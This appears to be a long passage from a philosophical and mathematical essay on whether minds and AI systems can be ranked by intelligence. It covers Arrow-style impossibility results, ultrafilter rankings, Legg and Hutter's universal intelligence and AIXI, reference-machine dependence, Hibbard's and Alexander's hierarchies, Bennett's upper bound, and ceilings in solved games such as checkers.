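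In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter called being undominated a necessary condition for an optimal agent. It is still necessary, but it rules out no agent when all computable environments count. To rank any agent above another, we have to leave out the perverse environments or give some environments more weight than others, as Legg and Hutter do by favouring simple ones.

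### Tasks as voters

Dominance requires a win or a tie on every task. A natural weaker standard is a win on most tasks. Suppose three AI systems, A, B and C, take three tests.

| Task | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| proving theorems | A | B | C |
| translation | B | C | A |
| planning | C | A | B |

If system A does better than B at proofs and planning, B does better than C at proofs and translation, and C does better than A at translation and planning, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two tasks to one. Unlike the Go programs that beat each other in a circle, these systems never compete directly. Each task ranks them clearly, and the circle comes from counting how many tasks each system wins against another. If the order on each task were random, the chance of such a circle would be 12 in 216.

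Another method awards 2 points for coming first on a task, 1 for second and 0 for last. In the table, all three systems get 3 points. But this method can reverse the order of two systems when neither has changed. Suppose A beats B on three of five tasks and C comes last on all five. A has 8 points and B has 7. C's developers then improve it until it comes second on the two tasks that B wins. That pushes A into last place on both, so A drops to 6 points and B leads with 7.

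The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every method of this kind has some such fault. He was thinking of voters and their preferences, but D’Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, apply his theorem to words like "healthy" and "intelligent", with aspects of health or intelligence in the place of voters. If there are at least three systems and a finite number of tasks, no method that uses only the order of the systems on each task can meet all these conditions:

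- It ranks every pair of systems, without circles.
- It works for every possible combination of results.
- If A does better than B on every task, A ranks above B.
- The order of A and B depends only on how A and B do, not on C.
- No single task always decides the order.

Comparing minds two at a time by which does better on more tasks can produce circles, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If minds instead get points for their place on each task, C's results can change the order of A and B. Dominance ranks one mind above another only if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. This meets the other conditions but leaves many pairs unranked.

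D'Ambrosio and Hedden consider which condition to give up. They think a mind that wins on every task should almost certainly rank first. The second condition is easier to doubt, since hardly anyone has extremely high verbal intelligence and extremely poor spatial reasoning, and a method for ranking people might not need to handle such a case. But theorists have found similar impossibility results under weaker versions of that condition. D'Ambrosio and Hedden prefer either to give up the requirement of a complete ranking without circles or to use more information than how minds rank on each task.

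### Vague rankings and missing ones

The extra information could be scores that are comparable across tasks. A weighted average of such scores meets the rest of Arrow's conditions, but someone still has to choose the weights. Suppose that system X scores 90 in mathematics and 40 in writing, while Y scores 60 in both. X has a higher average than Y only if mathematics gets more than 40% of the weight. If any weight from 30% to 70% is reasonable, the order of X and Y is unsettled.

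The order of X and Z is settled, because X has the higher average whenever mathematics gets more than 20% of the weight. X doesn't dominate Z, because Z is the better writer, so rough agreement about weights is enough to rank some pairs that dominance can't. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make this sort of judgement themselves when they say that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than humans by almost any plausible measure of narrowness.

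The comparison between X and Y is less clear. Perhaps neither is more intelligent and they aren't equal either. D'Ambrosio and Hedden lean instead towards the view that one is at least as intelligent as the other, but it is vague which. They argue from an example about health, in which Bill has muscles and joints in great condition and a mediocre heart. Suzy's muscles and joints are somewhat worse, and her heart gets healthier in tiny steps, from worse than Bill's to much better. At the start she is less healthy than Bill and at the end she is at least as healthy, but no single step seems to make the difference. Blurred boundaries like this are typical of vague words such as "tall".

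The two answers have different consequences for a peak when no other system beats X or Y. If X and Y have no order, there is no peak. If their order is only vague, each reasonable choice of weights puts one of them at the top or makes them tie, so there is a most intelligent system even though there is no fact about which one it is. Similarly, a country can have a largest city even if one city has more people, another covers more land, and nobody has said how to weigh population against area.

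### Seconds, words and essays

Weighted averages also require scores that can be meaningfully combined. A memory test might count words recalled, a puzzle test might measure seconds, and judges might only be able to rank essays. In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, Hedden and Nebel (2024) discuss a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya that seems to make such combinations impossible. She showed that if tasks fall into groups with different types of scale, and results can't be compared across groups, then under some plausible conditions the overall ranking must depend on one group alone. For example, the ranking could depend only on the essays, with the memory test not used even to break ties.

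Hedden and Nebel reject one of Khmelnitskaya's conditions, which requires the ranking to stay the same when the numbers on a scale are converted in a permitted way. That is sensible if someone switches from seconds to minutes. But her framework contains only numbers, so it can't distinguish a change of units from a real change in speed. Her conditions therefore also imply that if A ranks above B, A must stay above B when both become sixty times slower, even if speed was A's weakness and now matters more.

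Hedden and Nebel propose ranking by the quantities themselves, such as 60 seconds, instead of bare numbers, such as 60. A rule could then treat saving ten seconds as making up for forgetting one word, and it would give the same ranking in any units. This answers both Arrow's theorem and Khmelnitskaya's, so the theorems do not rule out an overall ranking of minds. But the proposal doesn't settle how many seconds a word is worth, and Hedden and Nebel suspect that no one method suits every concept. Chilson and Schwitzgebel can still object that there are many possible rankings and nothing to single out one of them.

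### A complete ranking without scores

Arrow's theorem requires a finite number of tasks. In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Alexander (2019) avoids the theorem by using infinitely many tasks, which lets him rank agents without scores or weights.

1. Make an endless list of environments, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. An agent earns a definite total reward in each.
2. To compare agents A and B, count each environment as a vote for whichever earns more there, or as a vote for a tie.
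3. Decide in advance which sets of environments are winning sets. The empty set is not one. A winning set stays winning if we add environments to it, and the overlap of two winning sets is also winning. For every set, either that set or the set of all the other environments is winning. Mathematicians call such a collection of winning sets an *ultrafilter*.
4. If the environments that vote for A form a winning set, A is more intelligent. If those that vote for B do, B is more intelligent, and if those that vote for a tie do, the agents are equal.

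Every comparison has exactly one result, because exactly one of the three groups of environments is a winning set. Two of the groups can't both be winning, because their overlap would then have to be winning too, and the empty set can't be. If none of the three were winning, then for each group the set of all other environments would be winning. But no environment belongs to all three of those sets, so the empty set would again have to be winning, which is impossible.

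The ranking also contains no circles. Suppose that A beats B and B beats C. The environments where A earns more than B form a winning set, and so do those where B earns more than C. The overlap of these two sets is also winning, and A earns more than C in every environment in it, so A beats C.

The three systems from the table show why Alexander needs infinitely many environments. If every pair of tasks were a winning set, "proofs and planning" and "proofs and translation" would both win, and so would their overlap, proofs alone. Proofs would then decide every comparison, so "translation and planning" could not be a winning set. With any finite list, the overlaps shrink to a single environment that decides every comparison, but with an infinite list they need not. An ultrafilter in which no single environment is a winning set is called *free*, and mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters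 exist.

Mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist, but also that nobody can give an explicit example of one. We can therefore know that a ranking based on a free ultrafilter exists without always being able to tell how it orders two agents. Some comparisons are easy, because A ranks above B under every free ultrafilter if A earns more in all but finitely many environments. But if A earns more in the even-numbered environments and B earns more in the odd-numbered ones, the result depends on the ultrafilter. A is more intelligent under those that count the even numbers as a winning set, and B is more intelligent under those that count the odd numbers as one.

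Alexander accepts this and suggests that different choices may measure different kinds of intelligence. That is reasonable, but it means his method replaces the choice of weights with a choice that can't be written down.

The method also has other drawbacks. No finite set is winning in a free ultrafilter, so the results of any finite number of tests, even a billion, have no effect on the ranking. The size of a lead doesn't matter either, so earning 10,000 more in an environment counts the same as earning 0.00001 more. Alexander defends this by comparing it to Elo ratings, which also don't depend on the margin of victory.

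The method can rank two agents as equal even when one dominates the other. Alexander describes a "team" that copies A if the first thing it observes is an even number and B if it is odd, and he proves that such a team always ties with one of its members. Suppose that A is better in environments that start with an even number and B is better in the rest. The team then does as well as the better member in every environment, so it dominates both. But if the environments that start with an even number form a winning set, the team only ties with A, because its improvement on A in the other environments does not affect the ranking.

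A complete ranking does not guarantee a peak either. Alexander's agents can choose any whole number as an action. If every environment on the list gave a higher reward for a larger first number, no agent would rank highest, as in the contest to recite digits of π.

### When abilities go together

Humans are easier to rank than minds in general, because human abilities tend to be correlated. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and psychologists have since found the same pattern in most kinds of mental test.

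Such correlations make it more likely that one person will beat another on every test. Suppose scores follow bell curves and the correlation between any two tests is 0.5, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. If two random people take *n* tests, the chance that one of them beats the other on all of them is 2/(*n* + 1). With ten tests that is 18%, compared with about 0.2% if the tests were unrelated. With 100 tests it falls to 2%, so such dominance still becomes rare as the number of tests grows.

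Averaging scores over more tests makes rankings more consistent. In this model, two separate sets of ten tests rank a random pair of people in the same order about 86% of the time, and two sets of 100 tests do so more than 95% of the time. The choice between Model X and Model Y then makes little difference for most pairs. Real tests are often more weakly correlated than those in the model, so two sets of them would agree less often.

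Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that the skills measured by IQ tests may go along with a broader set of abilities in humans. They also cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who thought that humans have several distinct, weakly connected kinds of intelligence. But their main point is about other minds, and chess programs already show that abilities correlated in humans need not be correlated in machines. Language models do show a pattern similar to that in humans. Ho and colleagues could predict many benchmark scores fairly well from one number per model. But those models have much in common in their design and training, so they are not a sample of all possible minds.

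### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares reply to the critics of the ladder in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that intelligence isn't a simple scalar quantity, but say this is also true among animals, and humans still reached the moon and are far ahead of chimpanzees. They argue that a similar gap could open between AI and us, even if AI systems have limitations.

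Humans can rank above chimpanzees without being better at every mental task. Chimpanzees probably beat us at some, as squirrels do if Kelly is right about acorns. But a weighting that put chimpanzees above humans would have to count almost nothing except those few tasks. Humans can also make up for many of their weaknesses. A person who can't remember thousands of hiding places can draw a map, while a chimpanzee that can't do algebra has no comparable workaround.

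Someone could object that humans chose the tasks. A moon landing is also the work of a whole society with centuries of science behind it, and Barack and Jaegle would attribute much of the achievement to that context. A person who grew up without language or schooling would compare less impressively with a chimpanzee. The gap between individuals is therefore smaller than the moon landing suggests, but humans still rank higher, since even chimpanzees raised in human homes don't learn algebra.

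The reply therefore lets us rank minds that are far enough apart, such as a human, a chimpanzee and an amoeba. If we count one mind as more intelligent than another only when every reasonable weighting of abilities agrees, the ranking can't be circular, because no single weighting gives a circular ranking. But it leaves some pairs unranked, because reasonable weightings may disagree about a dolphin and a gorilla, or about a person and a machine that is better at mathematics and worse at planning.

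There can be a most intelligent system even if not all systems fit into one ranking. A fourth system that did better than A, B and C at all three tasks would be the most intelligent of the four under any weighting, even though the other three would still beat each other in a circle. Such a system is possible because being good at one of these tasks doesn't require being bad at another, unlike in the two-door example, where an agent that gets only one choice can't go both left and right.

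## Universal intelligence and the most intelligent possible agent

Legg and Hutter's measure, universal intelligence, uses a formula to weight each task. It gives every agent a score between 0 and 1 that doesn't depend on how any other agent performs. AIXI, the idealised agent that Hutter regards as maximally intelligent, scores highest.

### Rewards from every computable environment

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an environment repeatedly sends an agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins turn out to be biased, an intelligent agent changes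 its guess.

Rewards replace instructions, much as a trainer uses treats to teach a dog a trick because explaining the goal doesn't work well. One environment can reward winning at chess and another can reward finding food, but the agent's only fixed aim is to collect as much reward as possible.

The framework also needs a way to compare early rewards with late ones. One agent might earn 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the second leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a cutoff by allowing only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. Each environment then has its own balance between early and late rewards. As before, V(*p*, *e*) is the total reward that agent *p* can expect in environment *e*.

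The measure covers every environment that a computer program could simulate, including those that involve chance. There are infinitely many, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following *Occam's razor*, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They point out that IQ tests rely on the same principle. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, using the rule 2*k*, where *k* is the number's position in the series. The rule 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but no examiner would accept that answer.

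The *Kolmogorov complexity* of something, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A typical random string of the same length has a K of about a trillion. An environment's weight is 2^(−K), so each extra bit of K halves the weight. A K of 10 gives a weight of 1/1,024, and a K of 20 gives a weight of about one in a million.

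The universal intelligence of agent *p* is

Υ(*p*) = Σ 2^(−K(*e*)) × V(*p*, *e*)

where the sum runs over all computable environments *e*. We can think of it as the reward that *p* would expect if a lottery chose its environment, with simple environments more likely to come up.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a very low score. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so it has little weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude learner that records which action has brought the best reward after each observation scores higher, because this works in many simple environments. Its score rises if it also remembers its previous action, and again if it plans two steps ahead.

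### Why AIXI comes first and no computer can run it

AIXI chooses each action in four steps:

1. It compares every computable environment with everything it has observed so far and rules out those that don't fit.
2. It weighs the rest by their simplicity and by how well they predicted the observations.
3. For each available action, it works out every possible future and its probability, assuming that it will also choose its later actions in this way.
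4. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

This is the best way to play the lottery, so AIXI has the highest universal intelligence. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states the general result that an agent has maximal universal intelligence if it is optimal for the weights in the measure. AIXI's top rank therefore follows from the definition and is not a discovery about minds. Legg and Hutter explain that they derived the measure from an ordering that Hutter had designed to match AIXI's equations.

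AIXI is not the best agent in every environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Every "yes" earns the note, but he shoots anyone who says "yes" to the thirteenth. After twelve profitable answers, AIXI would say "yes" again, while a less intelligent person who missed the pattern might say "no" and live. Legg and Hutter still count "yes" as the more intelligent answer, because it was the better choice given the evidence.

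Even AIXI scores less than 1, because some environments give no reward whatever the agent does. No agent scores 0, because other environments always give the maximum reward. The lowest-scoring agent is what Leike and Hutter call AIXI's "twin sister". It uses the same calculations to get as little reward as possible, so getting the lowest score is as hard as getting the highest.

No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K in every case. To prove that a 50-bit program is the shortest for some task, we would have to rule out all the shorter programs. Some of those keep running, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which will ever finish. A computer can improve its estimate of K by running more programs for longer, but it can't always know when the estimate is final. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore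 describe the measure as only asymptotically computable, so a practical test has to approximate it. Even if K were computable, working through all possible futures would take far too long.

In 2007, Legg and Hutter left open whether programs' scores might have an upper limit below AIXI's. Leike and Hutter later proved that they do not. Suppose that rewards after round *k* make up at most 1/2^*k* of the total. A program that takes AIXI's actions from a table for the first 10 rounds, then repeats one action forever, scores within 0.001 of AIXI. With a table for 20 rounds, it scores within a millionth. Such a program is possible, even though its table would be enormous and no general method can fill it in. With 10 possible observations per round, there are 10^20 possible histories after 20 rounds.

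No program reaches AIXI's score, so computable agents have a ceiling but no peak, like objects with mass and the speed of light.

### How a programming language can reverse the ranking

Suppose there are only two environments. Agent A earns 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second, while agent B earns 0.3 and 0.8.

| Agent | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Score with weights 1/2 and 1/4 | Score with weights 1/4 and 1/2 |
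|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.325 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.475 |

A's lead is 0.6 times the difference between the two weights, so A ranks higher exactly when the first environment has more weight. The weights depend on the *reference machine*, the idealised computer whose programs determine K. Choosing a reference machine is like choosing a programming language. If describing the first environment takes 1 bit in one language and describing the second takes 2, the weights are 1/2 and 1/4, and A comes first. In a language where the lengths are swapped, B comes first.

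The choice of language can change how universal intelligence ranks agents, although mathematicians usually regard that choice as unimportant. A program in one language also works in another if we add a translator, so K changes by at most the length of the translator. When K is in the billions, 1,000 bits hardly matter. But the weights in universal intelligence are powers of two, so a 1,000-bit change in K can change a weight by a factor of about 10^301. In the example with A and B, changing K by one bit for each environment is enough to reverse the order.

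The choice of language matters less for an agent that only predicts a sequence. Leike and Hutter note that it changes the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant, after which the predictor has learned the sequence. An agent that acts may never get the chance to learn, because its first mistake can be permanent or its assumptions can stop it from exploring.

Leike and Hutter use this to show how much the choice of language matters. They construct a language for any computable agent, such as one that does nothing. In the language for that agent, a very short program describes a world that behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing, but gives zero reward forever after any other action. An AIXI that uses this language also does nothing, unless it expects almost no reward from staying idle. Because it never tries anything else, it never learns that other actions wouldn't end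 its rewards. Leike and Hutter call this weighting of environments the *dogmatic prior*.

Three results follow for universal intelligence:

- Whatever language we use for scoring, an AIXI built on some other language scores almost as low as any agent can.
- Whatever language an AIXI uses, some scoring language gives it almost 0 while other agents get almost 1.
- Every computable agent, including the one that does nothing, scores almost as high as any agent can in some language.

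A dogmatic AIXI can even do worse than chance. If its language leads it to expect punishment for leaving a policy that predicts only every third digit correctly, it sticks to that policy, while guessing by coin flip would get half the digits right. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory". Each language has a most intelligent agent, but that agent can differ from one language to another.

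Legg and Hutter anticipated part of this problem. They suggested using only simple reference machines and expected that the choice among these would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. They also thought that natural choices would leave the order of simple agents, such as Deep Blue and the crude learner, mostly unchanged. This is plausible, since a language with a built-in punishment for doing anything is contrived, but it is hard to say what makes a language natural.

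Markus Müller tried to identify the most natural machines by imagining a random walk among machines. The walk is more likely to move from one machine to another if the first can imitate the second with a short program. The most natural machines would be the ones where the walk spends the most time in the long run, but the walk never settles into stable proportions.

Another proposal is to allow only languages with short translators to and from an agreed language. Somebody still has to choose the agreed language, and a language with short translators can be heavily biased. Leike and Hutter calculate that a dogmatic language can run ordinary programs with about 10 extra bits, even if its AIXI follows the policy the language enforces whenever it expects a reward above 0.001. The translator in the other direction has to describe that policy, but a policy of doing nothing takes few bits to describe.

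A third response is to make the agent explore more. One such agent, BayesExp, eventually does as well on average as its situation allows in every computable environment, whatever language it uses. But to do this it has to take actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by falling into a trap where every action is equally bad, since no agent could do better from there.

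### What a preference for simple worlds assumes

If all environments counted equally, the choice of language would not matter, but the no-free-lunch theorem implies that no agent would then be better on average than any other. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves a version of the theorem in which all possible worlds are equally likely, so the cases a learner has seen carry no information about the rest.

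Suppose the sun has risen on 1,000 mornings. If all histories of 1,001 mornings are equally likely, the chance of a sunrise tomorrow is 50%.

A preference for simplicity favors another sunrise. The program "always a sunrise" is short, while "a sunrise on the first 1,000 mornings and then none" also has to specify the number 1,000, which takes about 10 more bits. The history that ends with a sunrise therefore has roughly 1,000 times the weight of the one that ends without one. Some critics cite the no-free-lunch theorems against universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems don't apply because universal intelligence doesn't weight all environments equally.

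*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) goes further and calls the assumption of equal weights absurd for any real situation. It argues that general learning is possible if we assume only that the world has some structure, of any kind. That is still an assumption, though a modest one. In a world where patterns break as soon as they are well established, a gambler who bet against them would do better than AIXI. If such worlds had most of the weight, a different agent would rank first.

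Mathematics provides some support for favouring simplicity. If the weights of an infinite list of environments add up to 1, at most 1,000 of them can have a weight above 0.001, and at most a million can have one above a millionth. The weights must therefore eventually shrink as the environments become more complex. But the first billion environments can still be ranked in any order, and they might include all the ones that anybody will ever encounter.

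*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Hibbard (2011), in *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments*, objects that complex environments count for less even though they are usually harder. All the environments above some level of complexity together count for less than a single simple one.

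We can define a best prediction method without assuming that the world is simple. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) discusses predictors that are as reliable as any computable predictor, whatever sequence comes. One way to build such a predictor is to take a weighted average of the forecasts of a pool of predictors. If one member of the pool has a starting weight of 1/1,024, the average gives every sequence at least 1/1,024 of the probability that this member gives it. The average's total loss can therefore exceed this member's by at most 10 bits, even if the sequence goes on forever.

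This is a purely comparative standard, and it has a top, apart from a fixed loss at the start. However, if the pool contains every computable predictor, the average can't be computable, for the same reason that there is no best program for prediction.

### The sequence that defeats a predictor

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers programs that see a sequence of zeros and ones and predict the next digit. A program learns a sequence if it makes no more mistakes after some point. It may use as much time and memory as it likes, but for every computable predictor there is a computable sequence that it never learns:

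1. Choose any computable predictor and ask for its first prediction.
2. Write down the opposite digit as the first digit of the sequence.
3. Show the predictor the sequence so far, ask for its next prediction and write down the opposite.
4. Repeat step 3 forever.

The predictor is wrong every time. The sequence is computable, because a program can run the predictor and output the opposite of each prediction. For example, if a predictor starts with 0 and then always expects the last digit to repeat, the simple alternating sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on defeats it.

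Predictors that use chance have the same problem. The sequence can always continue with the digit the predictor considers less likely, so the predictor does little or no better than a coin toss. This is also why the average over all computable predictors can't be computable. If it were, it would lose at least one bit on every digit of a sequence built this way against it, while some program in the pool would predict that sequence perfectly. The gap between their total losses would grow without limit, but the average's total loss can exceed that of any program in the pool by only a fixed amount.

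We can always improve on a computable predictor by adding an exception for the sequence that defeats it. The new predictor continues that sequence as long as the digits match it, and after the first mismatch it predicts whatever the old one would. It learns every sequence the old predictor learns, plus the one that defeated it. If we compare predictors by which sequences they learn, every computable predictor is therefore dominated by another, so there is no peak. This works because the digits in this game don't depend on the predictions. When actions can change the environment, a perverse environment can keep any agent from being dominated.

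Legg also proved that stronger predictors must be more complex. The sequence that defeats a predictor is at most slightly more complex than the predictor, since a program can generate it by running the predictor and outputting the opposite of each prediction. A predictor that learns every sequence with a complexity of up to 1,000 bits must therefore have a complexity of about 1,000 bits or more. Otherwise, the sequence that defeats it would be among those it learns. Legg showed that such predictors exist for every limit on sequence complexity and need to be only slightly more complex than this minimum.

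A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always predicts 0 learns a sequence that starts with a million random digits and continues with zeros. But no simple program can learn all sequences up to a high level of complexity. So although AIXI has a short mathematical definition, a program that came close to its general powers would have to be long.

Beyond some level, mathematicians can't prove how strong a predictor is. Suppose a short program searched through all possible proofs until it found one showing that some predictor learns every sequence of up to *n* bits. The search program would then be a short description of that predictor, since stating *n* takes few bits. But such a predictor has no description much shorter than *n* bits, so for large *n* the search can never succeed. Legg estimates that this limit arises at about 1,000 bits for reasonable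 choices of language and axioms. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental, and that the same limits apply to agents that act to gain rewards.

### Levels that never end

Hibbard proposed a measure in which harder environments count for more and agents have time to learn. It uses a game between a *predictor* and an *evader*, which simultaneously choose 0 or 1. The predictor wins the round if the digits match. A predictor passes against an evader if it wins every round after some point. Hibbard sorts evaders into levels by their resources, and a predictor's intelligence is the highest level at which it passes against every evader.

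In one version, level *m* contains all evaders with at most *m* internal states. A one-state evader has no memory of its own and can react only to the predictor's last choice. There are four such evaders: one always plays 0, one always plays 1, one copies the predictor's last choice, and one plays its opposite. A predictor can pass against all four by keeping a list of them. In each round, it predicts what the first evader on the list would play, then crosses off every evader that would have played a different digit from the one actually played.

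The same method works at every level, but the number of evaders grows quickly, from up to 256 with two states to about 10^26 with ten. A predictor that can handle every evader at a given level needs many states itself, and an evader with enough states can imitate that predictor and always play the opposite of its prediction. Some finite machine passes each level, but every finite machine fails at some level, so none ranks first.

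Hibbard's other version ranks evaders by how fast their computing time grows as the game goes on. Alexander and Hibbard (2021), in *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, admit that the original list of growth rates was somewhat arbitrary and give several alternatives. Some computable growth rates are faster than every rate on the original list, and a predictor whose time budget grows that fast gets an infinite score. This score means only that the predictor passes every level on the list, since an evader with a still larger budget can beat it. Alexander and Hibbard also proved that no general procedure can tell which of two predictors has the higher level.

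Alexander doubts that ordinary numbers are suitable for measuring intelligence. In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019), he imagines a master agent that designs helpers forever. Each helper is significantly more intelligent than the one before, but the master keeps them all less intelligent than itself. If every significant improvement adds at least 1 point and the master has 1,000 points, a helper must eventually overtake it. Alexander argues that this follows from how numbers work, not from anything about intelligence.

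He uses *ordinals* instead, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. The smallest ordinal greater than every counting number is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. If the helpers are at levels 1, 2, 3 and so on and the master is at ω, each helper is a full level above the one before, but none reaches the master's level.

Alexander applies this scale to agents that only list the facts they know, forever, in an empty room. Some of these facts are about programs that name ordinals. A program that prints nothing names 0, and a program that prints only programs that name ordinals names the smallest ordinal greater than all of those. For example, a program that prints a name for 0 and stops names 1, and a program that prints names for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever names ω. An agent's intelligence is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal it knows a name for. Alexander thinks this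 captures part of intelligence because reaching much larger ordinals requires noticing a pattern and finding a creative way to go beyond it.

This scale has no highest level, because every ordinal has a next one. For any agent, we can describe another that also knows the name of a larger ordinal and so ranks higher. A weakness of this measure is that it ranks a dull agent that has memorised the name of one huge ordinal above an ingenious agent that has worked out many smaller ones.

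Alexander also proved that agent A ranks above agent B if A knows B's code and knows that everything B believes is true. A can then describe a program that prints every ordinal name B knows. That program itself names an ordinal larger than all of those, so A knows a larger ordinal than B. Alexander takes this as a reason to doubt that machines could keep designing more intelligent machines, since a designer normally knows the code of what it designs. He allows an exception when two designers each keep half of the code secret from the other.

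The argument is weaker for real designers. The programmers of a chess engine know its code and still lose to it, because they can't carry out its calculations in time. Alexander's agents have unlimited time to think, so speed gives them no advantage.

### Bennett's upper bound

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, claims to have found an upper bound on intelligence that doesn't depend on a reference machine. He thinks AIXI's problem comes from treating a mind as software, separate from the hardware that interprets it, which he compares to Descartes's separation of mind and body. In his framework, the agent is part of the environment, and a task consists of possible situations and the outcomes that count as correct in them.

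Bennett defines intelligence as the ability to generalise from few examples. An agent that has seen some examples of a task must choose among the policies that fit them. AIXI gives the most weight to the policy with the shortest description, but which policy that is depends on the language used to describe it. Bennett favours the *weakest* policy, the one that rules out the fewest outcomes. Suppose a cook has seen a recipe succeed three times, always in a blue bowl. A policy that requires a blue bowl and a policy that allows any bowl both fit these examples, but the second is weaker, so Bennett favours it.

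Bennett proves that if all tasks are equally likely, no rule generalises more efficiently than choosing the weakest correct policy. An agent also needs a vocabulary, the set of distinctions that its body and senses allow it to make. The most intelligent possible agent would choose the weakest correct policy and have every possible distinction available. Bennett says that nobody could build this agent in practice, since anything we build has a finite vocabulary.

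The bound avoids the choice of a programming language but relies on an assumption about tasks. Bennett gives all tasks the same weight because any other choice would mean that the environment prefers some goals to others. But equal weighting requires deciding what counts as one task. Dividing the states of the environment more finely creates more tasks, and some kinds of task may multiply faster than others. Bennett takes the states as given by the environment, so his bound is objective only if the environment has a single correct division into states.

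| Proposal | Basis for ranking | Main assumptions | Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | expected reward over all computable environments | a reference machine, and more weight for simple environments | AIXI, but no best computable agent |
| Legg | which sequences a predictor eventually learns | unlimited time, memory and data | no best computable predictor |
| Hibbard, finite version | the number of states of the evaders a predictor can beat | success at prediction represents intelligence | no best finite machine |
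| Alexander | the ordinals an agent can name | perfect logic, only true beliefs and endless time | no best mechanical agent |
| Bennett | how efficiently an agent generalises from examples | equally likely tasks and given states of the environment | the weakest correct policy with an unlimited vocabulary |

These results are compatible because they concern different classes of agents as well as different abilities. The two proposals with a peak include agents that nobody could build. The other three have no peak because a larger program, a machine with more states or an agent with more knowledge is always possible in principle. None of them shows that a real machine could keep improving forever, since it would eventually run out of matter or time.

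Bennett adds that extra intelligence can be useless, depending on the agent's task. He doubts that making a person more intelligent would improve their driving much, and if the task is to find meaning in random noise, no policy is better than any other.

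## Ceilings set by tasks and by physics

Some tasks have a best possible performance, and an agent that reaches it can't do better at the task by becoming more intelligent. Hutter notes that simple programs learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly just by playing against themselves. Perfect play also exists in chess, but nobody has found it.

### Solved games and weak opponents

Mathematicians usually credit Ernst Zermelo, who wrote about chess in 1913, with the theorem that exactly one of three things is true: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force at least a draw. The usual proof works backwards. We mark every finished position as a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, and then mark the positions one move earlier. If White is to move and can reach a White win, the current position is also a White win. If every move leads to a Black win, it is a Black win, and otherwise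 it is a draw. The same rule, with the colours swapped, applies when Black is to move. Repeating this eventually marks every position, including the starting position.

Nobody knows which of the three holds for chess, which has about 5 × 10^44 legal positions. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta finished a proof, begun in 1989, that neither side can force a win at checkers. They worked out the result of every position with ten pieces or fewer, about 39 trillion in all, and searched forward from the opening until the lines they needed reached one of these positions. A proof needs only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves, so they could skip most positions and finish with about 10^14 calculations, or one for every five million positions in the game.

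A person who checked one of those calculations every second would need three million years to finish, so no human has grasped the whole of checkers in the way McGinn imagines. But people can evidently get close to the ceiling of a game without solving it, since the champion Marion Tinsley lost fewer than ten games in about 40 years.

Even in a solved game, "best" can depend on the opponent, as it did for the two unbeatable chess bots. Suppose Gus and Hana play tic-tac-toe, always move first, never make a losing move and win whenever the opponent lets them. Gus opens in a corner and Hana in the centre. Their opponent, Ivo, picks his first reply at random and then plays perfectly. He loses to Gus seven times in eight, because the centre is the only safe reply to a corner opening. He loses to Hana only half the time, since any of the four corners is a safe reply to a centre opening.

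Now suppose Ivo learns one rule, to take the centre if it is free. He draws every game with Gus, but still loses half his games with Hana, who has already taken the centre. Gus and Hana are tied for best by the result each can guarantee, but either can come out ahead in number of wins. A third perfect player who noticed Ivo's habits could choose the opening to suit them and do as well as the better of the two each time. More intelligence can therefore still help a perfect player, as long as somebody else is making mistakes.

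### The least work that a multiplication needs

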